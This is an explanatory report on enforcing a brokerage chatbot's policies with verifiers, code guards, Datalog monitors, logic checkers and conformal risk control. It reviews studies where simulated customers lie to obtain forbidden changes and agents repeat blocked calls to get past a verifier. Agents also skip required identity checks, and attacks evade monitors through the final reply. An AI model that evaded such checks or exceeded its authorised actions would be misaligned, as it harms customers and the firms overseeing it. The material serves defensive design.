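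Kang and colleagues also simulated customers who lied about their eligibility to get forbidden changes. Over 20 airline tasks with four trials each, these attacks succeeded 20% of the time without a verifier, 12.5% with PolicyGuard and 8.7% with PolicyGuide. The two verifiers differ by about three runs out of 80, which is weak evidence that PolicyGuide is safer.

PolicyGuide guides the agent more than it restricts it. It blocks the first unauthorised account change after each customer message but allows any others until the customer writes again. In a stress test that forced the agent to repeat a blocked call immediately, all 13 repeats went through. Its schedule of checks also leaves gaps between customer messages. In eight telecom runs, the agent told the customer that a human was needed but failed to make the transfer before the next check. A chatbot could break R5 in the same way.

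PolicyGuide also made conversations take about 5.5 times as long as they did without a verifier, and its checks cost $0.34 to $0.56 per conversation. At those prices, the brokerage would pay $17,000 to $28,000 a month, whereas it would pay roughly $560 at PolicyGuard's extra cost on the airline tasks with GPT 5.4. The brokerage could reserve PolicyGuide's approach for procedures with several ordered steps, such as recovering a locked account.

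### Shared blind spots

If a chatbot violates a rule in 1% of drafts and a checker misses 5% of violations, it is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that 0.05% of drafts will be violations that reach customers. The correct formula is

P(violation sent) = P(violation) × P(checker misses it | the chatbot wrote it)

The second term is the miss rate on this chatbot's own violations, which can be much higher than the rate on a published test. Suppose both models misread the margin rules in the same way, and 40 of the 100 violating drafts come from that misreading. If the checker misses 30 of those and 3 of the other 60, customers receive 33 violations instead of 5.

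Adding another checker also helps less if it tends to miss the same violations as the first. If two checkers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the violations, the share that both miss is m₁m₂ plus the covariance of their misses, which is positive when they tend to fail on the same drafts. If each checker misses 5% of violations, both miss 0.25% if their misses are independent and 5% if they miss exactly the same ones.

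Two models can share blind spots because they learned from similar text or had the same developer. They may also use the same outdated help page, or the verifier may treat the agent's statements as fact. Kang and colleagues found two errors of this last kind in PolicyGuard. One verifier accepted the agent's false claim that a gift card would cover a fare difference, and another accepted a false claim that a certain flight existed. The airline's booking software rejected both requests, so no harm resulted.

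These cases don't show how often shared errors occur, and the comparison with GPT 5.4's self-review showed that a second copy of the same model can catch mistakes. Kang and colleagues always used an agent and verifier from the same company, so their tests cannot show whether using models from different companies would help. They suggest letting the verifier look up facts itself. The brokerage's verifier should read a refund from the account record rather than the chatbot's summary, which may contain the error the verifier is supposed to catch.

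## Enforcing rules in program code and formal logic

Ordinary program code can protect R1 and R2, just as the airline's booking software stopped the requests that PolicyGuard's verifiers had wrongly accepted. Formal logic can also be used to check some written answers, but a language model first has to translate them into logical statements.

### Why actions are easier to control than prose

A customer can ask for a refund in thousands of ways, and the chatbot can promise one in just as many. To pay the refund, however, the model has to write a tool call such as

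`refund_fee(account = 4471, amount = 35.00)`

The arguments are typed, so the tool accepts only an account number and an amount of money. A guard, a piece of code that allows or blocks tool calls, can compare the amount with a limit without interpreting any language. If every refund goes through one program, the guard has to run in only one place. Promises made in prose are harder to check, because a sentence such as "You're covered for that fee" may or may not be a promise of money, and it could appear in any reply.

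Types control only the form of an argument. If the refund tool had an argument called `identity_verified`, the model could set it to "true" for a customer whose identity was never verified. The guard should take such facts from records that the model can't change.

### R1 and R2 as guards

The brokerage's first two rules fit into a few lines of pseudocode:

```
guard(call, session):

    # R1: identity check before any use of an account
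    if call.tool is read_account or refund_fee:
        if session.verified_customer is not owner(call.account):
            BLOCK "Verify the customer's identity first."

    # R2: at most $50 in 30 days without an employee
    if call.tool is refund_fee:
        if call.amount <= 0:
            BLOCK "The amount must be positive."
        recent = this customer's unapproved refunds, last 30 days
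        if recent + call.amount > 50 and no employee approved this refund:
            BLOCK "Hand the conversation to an employee."

    ALLOW
```

The identity-check program sets `verified_customer`, and the refund ledger supplies `recent`.

Suppose Dana passes the identity check and asks for a $35 fee back. Her only other refund in the past 30 days was $10. The model requests `refund_fee(4471, 35.00)`. Dana owns account 4471, so the call satisfies R1. Her 30-day total would be $45, so the call also satisfies R2, and the guard allows the refund.

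The next day Dana passes the identity check again and asks for a $20 fee back. This refund would bring the total to $65, and no employee has approved it. The guard blocks the call before it reaches the refund program, and the model gets the message about handing over. This happens even if Dana has convinced the model that she deserves the money, because the total is still $65.

A guard that compared each refund separately with $50 would have allowed both. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) calls this a cumulative sum violation, in which every step passes its own check but the whole breaks the policy. Even a guard that adds up the refunds can fail if two calls arrive together. If $10 has already been refunded, the guard could approve two simultaneous requests for $35 because each alone would bring the total to $45, but together they would bring it to $80. The check and the payment therefore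 have to be a single operation that locks the ledger. In the airline tests in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, agents made more than one call in about 34% of the turns with tool calls, although the airline's policy allowed only one at a time.

### Generating guards from a policy document

Writing two guards by hand is easy, but a full policy may need dozens. At IBM, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, had language models write them. The process, later called ToolGuard, has three stages before release:

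1. A model links each rule in the policy to the tool it restricts, cites the supporting passages, and writes examples of compliant and violating requests. An expert can correct the result.
2. Ordinary software generates the skeleton of the program from the tools' specifications. For the airline in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, this came to more than 800 lines.
3. A model turns the examples into tests and writes a function for each rule. It revises the code until every test passes or it runs out of attempts.

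During a conversation, the guard runs before each tool call. It can use the call's arguments, the conversation and the results of read-only lookups. If it blocks the call, the agent receives an explanation and can change its plan.

Errors occurred at each stage. GPT-4o found 77% of the policy passages that applied to each tool, and adding irrelevant policies to the document made its mapping noticeably worse. Zwerdling and colleagues wrote 61 tests for the generated code. The best guards passed 82% of them on average when people had done the mapping and 75% when a model had. In many of the failures, the guard blocked a compliant call because faulty code stopped before finishing the check.

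The guards still helped considerably on 22 airline tasks in which the customer requests something forbidden. The share of successful attempts rose from 45.0% to 68.5%, and pass^10 rose from 0.227 to 0.500. When the agent instead reread the policy before each action, pass^10 rose only to 0.273. That method produced 786 warnings, but the agent could ignore them.

All 22 tasks involved forbidden requests, so the experiment didn't measure how many legitimate requests the guards would block. Blocking legitimate requests was ToolGuard's weakness in the later PolicyGuard tests. According to Kang and colleagues, the public code doesn't give guards the conversation history, although the original design includes it.

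Today's models would presumably write better code than those of early 2025, but the tests in the third stage would still come from the same reading of the policy as the guard. If the first model misreads a rule, the guard can pass every test and still be wrong. A brokerage that tries ToolGuard should therefore have its compliance staff write some of the tests. ToolGuard is now a beta component in the agent-building software Langflow, according to Langflow's *Policies (Beta)*.

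### FORGE and its event graph

FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, keeps the rules separate from the program that enforces them. The rules are in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. R1 might read:

`Deny(a) :- UsesAccount(a, c), not Verified(c).`

A Datalog rule can deny any action that uses a customer's account when no record shows that the customer passed the identity check. A denial overrides any rule that would allow the action. With a finite set of records, Datalog evaluation always finishes, and the same records always give the same decision. Staff can also check the rules for contradictions before release.

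FORGE records messages, tool calls and results in a graph that connects each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. A rule can follow these connections back through any number of steps. For example, it could require a refund to depend on an approval from the current conversation rather than an earlier one.

An action that the rules deny never runs, provided that every relevant action goes through FORGE and the facts FORGE receives are accurate.

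The evaluation used 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, with four trials per task. Agents had the written policy in their prompts both with and without FORGE. The table gives success rates in percent, without FORGE and then with it:

| Model | Airline, pass^1 | Airline, pass^4 | Retail, pass^1 | Retail, pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5 → 86.0 | 64.0 → 72.0 | 88.4 → 89.0 | 77.2 → 78.9 |
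| GPT-5.2 | 63.0 → 77.5 | 34.0 → 62.0 | 82.9 → 86.0 | 64.0 → 67.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5 → 81.0 | 76.0 → 68.0 | 87.5 → 87.3 | 74.6 → 77.2 |
| Average | 74.7 → 81.5 | 58.0 → 67.3 | 86.3 → 87.4 | 71.9 → 74.6 |

Some of these changes are due to chance. Gemini's airline score fell, but the whole fall came from the 48 of 50 airline tasks in which FORGE blocked nothing. Part of GPT-5.2's gain was also chance. With FORGE, it completed 14 more airline tasks in all four trials, but FORGE had blocked nothing in four of those 14.

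The tasks in which FORGE blocked a call are better evidence. Average success on these tasks rose from 38.6% to 69.7% for the airline and from 74.0% to 82.3% for the retailer. FORGE blocked at least one call in 68 of 600 airline trials and 131 of 1,368 retail trials, and the agent still completed the task in about four-fifths of those trials. Most often, the agent had skipped a required lookup, identity check or confirmation. In 22 calls, it had added baggage that the customer hadn't requested.

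Here too, some agents succeeded despite skipping a required step. In 17 retail trials without FORGE, the agent looked up products before authenticating the customer, which the policy forbids. Thirteen of those trials received full marks because the final state of the database was correct.

With 32 agents running at once, the monitor took a median of 0.19 milliseconds to make each decision, or 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's side. By comparison, PolicyGuard's checks took several seconds. FORGE increased average running time by less than 7% and cost by less than 4%.

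FORGE is fast partly because most of its rules don't interpret language, but this also limits them. FORGE's airline rules accept a customer's confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation, so a "yes" to one change can also authorise the next. Kang and colleagues criticise PCAS, another Datalog system whose lead author also led the work on FORGE, because PCAS's airline rules search the dialogue for listed keywords and can miss a paraphrase. A FORGE rule can call a language model to judge a text instead, but the result is then only as reliable as the model's judgement.

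Strict rules can also stop an agent from completing ordinary tasks. On AgentDojo, a test that hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, one FORGE policy cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 83.7% to 62.5%.

### Guidance compared with enforcement

In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) directly compare telling agents the required order of steps with enforcing it. They work for Skilder, whose product gives an agent tools and instructions only for the roles it has taken on. Their experiment simulated the product's access controls.

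In the scenario, a business customer demands a refund after an outage. The agent must verify what the customer is entitled to, create a ticket, offer a 30-day extension and then offer a 50% service credit. It may refund up to $500 only after the customer has declined both offers. All agents could retrieve this policy. In two of the five setups, the router, the program through which tool calls pass, also blocked any refund until the earlier steps were on record. Six models each made five attempts per setup:

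| Setup | Premature refunds | Trials with a blocked refund | Valid refund after a block | Whole task correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools available, guidance only | 9 of 30 | – | – | 20 of 30 |
| Specialist agents, guidance only | 18 of 30 | – | – | 9 of 30 |
| Skilder, guidance only | 5 of 30 | – | – | 25 of 30 |
| All tools available, order enforced | 0 of 30 | 8 | 6 | 27 of 30 |
| Skilder, order enforced | 0 of 30 | 12 | 8 | 24 of 30 |

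A working sequence rule should produce these zeros. They don't depend on Skilder's roles, since the rule worked just as well for agents that could use every tool from the start. In 6 of the 20 trials with a blocked refund, the agent never went on to make a valid one. A firm therefore needs a fallback, such as an employee, for agents that get stuck. Enforcement had no consistent effect on overall success, and with 30 trials per setup the differences could be due to chance.

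Another scenario tested a $500 limit similar to R2. A customer demanded $1,200, and the agent was supposed to refund nothing and escalate the request. With Skilder, no refund above $500 went through in 60 trials, but only one agent tried to exceed the limit. In nine trials, the agent violated the policy by paying $500, which the customer hadn't agreed to accept as a substitute. The brokerage's chatbot might similarly offer $50 to calm a customer who wants $120. The guard could prevent this by also requiring each refund to match a particular fee on the account.

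### Checking an answer against formulas

To check a written answer with logic, software first needs the policy as formulas. Let *a* be the refund requested, *r* the customer's unapproved refunds in the past 30 days, *E* the statement that an employee has approved the refund, and *F* the statement that the chatbot may pay it now. R2 becomes

F if and only if (E or r + a ≤ 50)

A language model then translates the reply into premises (the facts it relies on) and a conclusion. A solver, a program that determines whether formulas can all be true together, searches for a case in which the policy and the premises are true but the conclusion is false. If none exists, the conclusion follows. The solver also searches for a case in which all three are true. If none exists, the reply contradicts the policy. If both kinds of case exist, the answer is undetermined.

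Here are three replies to a customer who wants a $35 fee back. The conclusion is F each time:

| Reply | Premises | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "You've had no refunds in the past 30 days, so I can pay this now." | a = 35, r = 0 | Follows, because 35 ≤ 50 |
| "You had $20 back last week and nobody has approved more, but I can pay this now." | a = 35, r = 20, not E | Contradicts the policy, because 55 > 50 |
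| "I can pay this now." | a = 35 | Undetermined: true if r = 0, false if r = 20 and no employee has approved it |

For the third reply, the solver can return both cases. The chatbot's software can then look up *r* in the ledger and have the model rewrite the answer.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells this method as Automated Reasoning checks, part of its Bedrock Guardrails service. AWS promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees that AI responses adhere to defined business rules" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). An, Bayless and colleagues give the technical account in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

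A language model translates the policy document into formulas section by section, and software merges variables that mean the same thing. Staff can review the rules in structured English and test them on sample questions. At runtime, three language models translate each reply separately, and a solver compares their translations. By default, the service gives a verdict only if all three agree, but a firm can set a different confidence threshold. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* explains that the service labels anything below the threshold "TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS" to avoid an incorrect verdict.

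An and colleagues report soundness above 99%, but they define it in an unusual way:

soundness = 1 − (wrongly approved answers / all answers checked)

Their main test produced these counts:

| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
| Wrong, incomplete or unanswerable | 10 | 548 |

The service wrongly approved ten answers in 1,689 decisions, which gives a soundness of 99.4%. A checker that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%. The ten errors were 1.8% of the answers that the service should have rejected and 5.6% of its approvals. It approved only 14.9% of the correct answers, and its overall accuracy was 42.4%.

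An and colleagues chose the measure because their customers want to know how likely a request is to be wrongly approved. They accept the low approval rate because a model can revise an unapproved answer or an employee can take over. That is reasonable, but the 99.4% depends on the share of bad answers in the test, about a third, and on requiring all three translations to agree. The test used 563 question-and-answer pairs, each checked three times. Most of the bad answers were made mechanically, for example by removing a condition or reversing a claim, and An and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot's real errors may look different. No one had corrected the translated policies by hand, so a firm that reviews its formulas might do better.

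If the same rates held for 10,000 replies of which 1% were wrong, the service would approve about 1,479 correct replies and two wrong ones. It would withhold approval from 98 wrong replies and 8,421 correct ones. Soundness would be 99.98%, but 85% of replies would need to be revised or handled by an employee.

When three language models judged answers in the same test and all three had to approve, they accepted 366 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. The logical checker approved a third as many wrong answers but fewer than half as many correct ones. Revision can recover some of the difference. With policies from six businesses, three rounds of feedback and rewriting raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. However, the checker itself judged the rewritten answers, so this increase doesn't show how many were correct.

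Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* adds that the service needs the complete reply, supports only US English and doesn't block anything. The firm's own software must decide what to do with each finding.

### Where errors remain

**Mistranslated policy.** An and colleagues had the service translate Ryanair's refund policy. The policy has a general rule that passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, but it lists exceptions elsewhere, including one for passengers denied boarding. The translation made both the general rule and the denied-boarding exception unconditional. When the service checked a correct answer about denied boarding, it reported a contradiction and identified the two rules. Other mistakes, such as leaving out the 30-day total in R2, don't create a contradiction that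 would reveal them.

Several hours of human correction to the Ryanair rules reduced wrong approvals from 2 to 0 among 18 bad answers and raised correct approvals from 11 to 20 among 44 good ones. The improvement is useful, but 18 bad answers are far too few to show that the corrected rules never approve a bad one.

**Mistranslated reply.** Requiring three translations to agree reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10 in the main test, but it also eliminated nearly half the correct approvals. All three models can still make the same mistake, such as dropping "usually" from "we usually refund this fee". The service also checks only what the policy's variables can express. If a reply correctly explains a refund and then recommends an index fund, a checker built for the refund policy could approve the explanation and miss the recommendation, which breaks R3.

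**False input data.** The solver assumes that the reply's premises are true. If a reply says "You've had no refunds in the past 30 days" when the ledger shows a $40 refund, the conclusion can still be valid, so the firm's software should compare such premises with its records. In an AWS example, a student's claim to an extension may pass on a fake doctor's note if the policy has no variable for fakes. Guards have the same weakness. An error like Meta's in comparing email addresses could record the wrong person in `verified_customer`, and the R1 guard would then give a stranger access to the account. Stettler and colleagues' sequence rule relies on recorded steps, so an agent that logged an offer without making it could also satisfy the rule.

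**Actions that bypass the check**

FORGE can't block an action sent through a connection it doesn't monitor. At a brokerage, the more likely problem is a second tool with the same effect as a checked one, such as a tool that pays "goodwill credits". The brokerage should list every tool that can move money and put the R2 check in the payment system itself, so that it applies to all of them.

Written replies may also bypass the guard, such as when a chatbot announces a refund that the guard has blocked. In FORGE's AgentDojo tests, the attacks that still had an effect worked through the agent's final reply, which FORGE wasn't set up to check.

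## What can and cannot be guaranteed

A guard that blocks an $80 refund doesn't stop the chatbot from writing "I've refunded your $80". The usual arguments that nobody can guarantee compliance when a chatbot writes its own replies are sound under their assumptions, but those assumptions don't hold for every rule or design.

### Every sentence has some probability

A standard language model scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax, a function that never returns exactly zero. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that every string of tokens therefore has a nonzero probability, including "You can't lose more than you deposit." If the software samples from all the tokens, prompts and training can make this sentence less likely but can't rule it out.

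A nonzero probability may still be too small to matter. If a forbidden reply has 12 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 1%, the whole reply has a probability of 10⁻²⁴. With one chance per conversation, the brokerage would wait about 2 × 10¹⁹ months to see it. The risk depends on the total probability of all replies that break the rule, which can be large even if each exact wording is rare.

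Many chatbots also truncate the set of tokens they choose from. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) calls the excluded tokens unreachable, so truncation does make some forbidden sentences impossible. But the software excludes tokens because they are improbable, regardless of whether they violate policy. Suppose a customer asks whether margin losses are limited to the deposit, and the model gives "No" a probability of 0.55, the false "Yes" 0.40 and everything else 0.05. Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 keeps both answers and raises the probability of the false one to 0.42.

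Always choosing the most probable token removes the randomness, but any customer wording that leads to a violation will then do so every time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used a model to reword harmful queries without changing their meaning and found that the probability of a harmful answer was sensitive to these small changes.

The sampling argument fails if people choose the set of possible replies. With approved answers or constrained decoding, any text outside the set has zero probability, however highly the model would have scored it.

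### Bounds for one prompt and for every prompt

For free text, software can sometimes calculate a range for the probability of a violation. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explores a model's possible replies to one prompt, starting with the most probable, and runs a fixed check on each finished reply. If the replies that pass account for 90% of the probability and those that fail for 2%, the remaining 8% is unexplored, so the probability of a violation lies between 2% and 10%. This range has no sampling error, but it applies only to that exact prompt, and the method needs the model's token probabilities. The calculation also counts any violation that the check misses, such as a disguised recommendation, as compliant.

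*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves, within a simplified framework, that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompts can trigger it, and longer prompts can make it more likely. Customers can write any prompt, so training that only makes investment recommendations rarer would not stop a customer who finds a prompt that triggers one.

That result concerns the model alone, and a check outside the model can restore a bound. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, add a small guide model, trained only on text about the permitted subjects, that never reads the customer's message. The software sends a draft only if the chatbot's probability for it is not too many times higher than the guide's. Whatever the customer writes, the probability of sending a particular reply y is then at most

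2^(kN) × T × G(y)

Here N is the reply's length in tokens, G(y) is the probability the guide assigns to the reply, T is the number of drafts the software may try, and k sets how much higher than G(y) the chatbot's probability may be. A clever prompt can't raise G(y), because the guide doesn't receive the prompt.

Emde and colleagues tested the method on medical questions. When they capped the probability of every off-topic reply in their test set at 10⁻⁵, the system rejected 15% of on-topic replies, and its score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. The bound applies to each reply separately, and there are far too many off-topic replies to add up their bounds. The guide may also fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, such as "you can lose more than you deposit" and "you can't lose more than you deposit". The brokerage could use this method to keep its chatbot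 from discussing tax fraud, but not to guarantee R3 or R4.

### Small probabilities over many conversations

If each of n conversations has an independent probability p of containing a violation, the probability of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the brokerage's 50,000 conversations a month, this gives:

| Violation rate, p | Expected conversations with a violation | Chance of at least one |
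|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | Almost exactly 100% |
| 0.01% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 0.001% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.0001% | 0.05 | 5% |

At a violation rate of 0.1%, the chance of a month with no violations is about 2 × 10⁻²². To have a 95% chance of a month with no violations, the brokerage would need a rate of about one in a million.

Real conversations don't all carry the same risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the more general formula 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ) and note that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. For example, if all 50 expected violations come from 500 margin questions with a 10% risk each, the brokerage can remove them by answering those questions with stored text, without improving the model.

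Violations may also share a cause instead of occurring independently, which affects the chance of at least one violation but not the expected number. For example, if a faulty help page leads to 1,000 violations in one month out of twenty and none in the other nineteen, the average is still 50 a month, but 95% of months have no violations.

### Undecidable policies

The second argument comes from the theory of computation. A policy is decidable if some program reaches the correct verdict on every reply. Some precisely stated policies are undecidable, for example "never send a program that would delete a file when run". Suppose we had a perfect checker for this policy. We could take any program that deletes no files, add a command at the end that deletes one, and run the checker on the result. The new program deletes a file only if the original finishes, so the checker's verdict would show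 whether the original finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this for every program.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) applies computability theory to chatbots. If a model can produce every possible text, a guardrail that blocks all violations and no compliant replies exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any given reply complies. If the policy is undecidable, any guardrail that blocks all violations also blocks infinitely many compliant replies.

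Real replies have a maximum length, however, so there are finitely many of them. A perfect guardrail is therefore possible in principle, since it could list every forbidden reply. *LLM Censorship* (2023), which used similar reasoning about malware, acknowledges that the undecidability result does not technically apply to real computers. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 300 tokens, there are about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible replies, so nobody could compile such a list in practice.

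Infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare. A related proof shows that language models must state falsehoods on infinitely many inputs. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the total probability of those inputs can be as small as we like. Amer and colleagues show that something similar is true of guardrails. A guardrail can pass only the compliant replies in a finite set that covers nearly all of the probability, and block everything else. It then never passes a violation and rarely blocks a compliant reply. A library of approved answers works the same way, although a real library covers much less of what customers ask.

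Many narrow rules are decidable. A program can always determine whether a reply contains a banned phrase or a refund exceeds $50. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can be exact if it observes every action and can stop any of them, even when no program could predict from the text alone whether the action would happen. This is why R1 and R2 can have exact guards.

R3 is hard to enforce for a different reason: people disagree about what it forbids. Amer and colleagues assume that someone has already settled which texts are violations. They prove a result about messages that lead the recipient to a harmful action, but they assume a recipient who carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They state that this is "not a theorem about persuasion", so the result doesn't show that R3 is undecidable for real customers.

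### Why language models state falsehoods

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, study base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training. They compare writing true statements with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid. A model's probabilities can serve as a judge, by counting a statement as valid if its probability is above a certain threshold. If this judge often makes mistakes, the model will usually write falsehoods too:

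error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V| / |E| − δ

|V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements the model could plausibly write. The misjudgement rate is for an even mix of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that ordinary training tends to keep small. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a simple consequence. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. An unusual account fee mentioned in one old document is a similar kind of fact.

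Further training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know. But most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores better. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the model's expected score only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. The brokerage could score its own tests this way and give zero points for handing the question to an employee.

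The lower bound also covers models that can decline to answer, but it doesn't make falsehoods inevitable. A model that often misjudges statements can still avoid writing false ones, though only if it is miscalibrated (δ is large). Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that never hallucinates would be easy to build from a database of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else. This is close to the approved-answer design.

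Declining has a cost, which Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates. If a share μ of drafts contain violations and the firm wants at most a share α among those it sends, it must withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of all drafts. To get from 3% to 1%, the brokerage would have to withhold at least 2% of its drafts. It would reach that minimum only if every withheld draft really was a violation.

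### Choosing a threshold with conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method that chooses this threshold from labelled examples and bounds the expected loss on the next case. The method works with any checker, but a poor checker will block more compliant drafts.

Let λ be the strictness of the check and Lᵢ(λ) the loss in calibration conversation i at that strictness. For the brokerage, the loss is 1 if a violation passes the check and 0 otherwise. Let B be the largest possible loss, here 1, and α the target. With n calibration conversations, the method chooses the smallest λ for which

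(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra B allows for the worst possible result in the next conversation. The theorem then guarantees that the expected loss in that conversation is at most α, on three main conditions:

1. The calibration conversations and the next one are exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely, as if someone had shuffled them.
2. A stricter check never increases the loss in any conversation.
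3. The loss never exceeds B, and the strictest setting brings it down to α or less. Blocking every draft would do this.

The proof relies on exchangeability. If we know the n + 1 conversations but not their order, each is equally likely to be the next one, so the expected loss on the next conversation is the average loss over all n + 1.

Suppose the brokerage's reviewers label 1,999 conversations in which the checker scored every draft but blocked none. The target is 1%, so the condition becomes (violations that pass + 1) / 2,000 ≤ 0.01, which allows at most 19. The results might be:

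| Block drafts scoring at least | Conversations in which a violation passes | (Violations + 1) / 2,000 | Conversations handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 47 | 2.4% | 60 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 1.4% | 110 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 1.0% | 190 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 0.4% | 420 |

The brokerage would choose 0.5 and expect about 4,750 handovers a month. If reviewers had found one more violation in that row, it would have had to choose 0.3 and expect about 10,500.

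The second condition restricts what can happen after a block. If the software permanently hands the conversation to an employee, a stricter check can only end the chatbot's part sooner, so the loss can't rise. If the chatbot revises its draft instead, a stricter check might block a harmless draft and lead to a revision that contains a violation. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to other losses, but only if the algorithm is stable, which roughly means that its choice depends little on any single example.

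Collecting the calibration data from real customers is also a problem, because they would receive the violations that the checker didn't block. Employees could pose as customers instead, but their conversations may not be exchangeable with real ones.

### What the average hides

A 1% bound still allows violations in 500 conversations a month. The bound also holds only on average over the calibration samples the brokerage might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can lead to a threshold that is too lenient. For example, a threshold with a true violation rate of 1.3% has about a one-in-ten chance of showing 19 or fewer violations in 1,999 conversations. Other methods can bound the rate with a stated confidence, but they usually need more data or a stricter threshold.

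The bound also averages over different kinds of conversation. If margin questions make up 4% of conversations and account for every violation that passes, an overall rate of 1% means that a quarter of margin conversations contain one. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) addresses a similar problem in tool calls by setting a separate threshold and target for each type of argument. The brokerage could do the same for each rule or subject, but every group would need its own examples. Even with no violations among them, the formula requires at least 99 examples per group for a 1% target and 999 for a 0.1% target.

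Bounds that hold with high confidence need more examples. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate how many examples a system needs for an 80% chance of certifying that its error rate is at most 10%. If the true rate is 5%, it needs 179 examples for a single group and 450 per group for fifty groups. If the true rate is 9%, the fifty groups need 13,407 examples each. Certifying a chatbot that barely meets its target therefore takes far more examples than certifying one that meets it comfortably.

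### When the bound stops holding

**The customers change.** After a market crash, the brokerage may get many more margin questions than it had in its calibration data. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which applies conformal methods to an email filter, gives a rule for how much such a change weakens the bound. If the old and new cases differ by a total variation distance of ε, meaning that the probability of any event changes by at most ε, a bound of α becomes α + ε. An ε of 2 percentage points would raise the brokerage's 1% bound to 3%, but the firm usually doesn't know ε. Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another where the model's basic error rate exceeded the target, and the system missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. Methods that give recent examples more weight or continually adjust the threshold can help with gradual change, but they need newly labelled conversations.

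**The policy changes.** If the brokerage widens R3 to cover account types, some calibration conversations that reviewers marked as compliant become violations. Reviewers must relabel them before anyone recalculates the threshold. The NASD notice similarly requires firms to update their supervisory procedures when their products or the rules change.

**The model changes.** A new chatbot model writes different drafts, and a new checker gives the same drafts different scores. *ConformalGuard* recommends freezing an updated checker, collecting and scoring a fresh calibration set, and recalculating before release. The same applies when the system prompt changes, because that also changes what the chatbot writes.

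**Users adapt.** If customers discover that the checker passes recommendations phrased as hypotheticals, they may start asking for hypotheticals. The threshold then influences the conversations it is meant to control. In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) start with the safest threshold and relax it in small steps, collecting new data at each step and leaving a margin for people's reactions. Their guarantee holds only if a small change in the threshold causes a limited change in the losses. That assumption may be reasonable for loan applicants, their example, but one successful trick posted online could change attackers' behaviour overnight.

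A low average error rate gives little protection against attackers. Amer and colleagues note that if a share *a* of conversations are attacks, a share *s* of them succeed, and each success costs at least *c*, the expected loss per conversation is at least *a* × *s* × *c*. If 1% of the brokerage's conversations are attacks, 20% of them succeed, and each success costs $1,000, the firm loses at least $2 per conversation, or $100,000 a month.

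### The strongest guarantee for each rule

The guarantees below assume the design already chosen for the brokerage, in which the chatbot writes freely only about a short list of harmless subjects. Even on those subjects, the firm can only put an upper bound on how often a reply recommends a fund.

R5 is the hardest rule to guarantee because software has to recognise a complaint before it can force a handover. For a 1% bound on missed complaints, the brokerage could use 199 labelled complaints, of which the software may miss at most one. If one conversation in fifty contains a complaint, reviewers would have to read about 10,000 conversations to find 199. They couldn't read only the conversations the software flagged, because those would include none of the complaints it missed.

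| Rule | Strongest defensible guarantee | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| R1: identity check first | The model receives no account data, and no account tool runs, until the identity check succeeds | The check identifies the right person, the guard's code is correct, and every route to account data passes through it |
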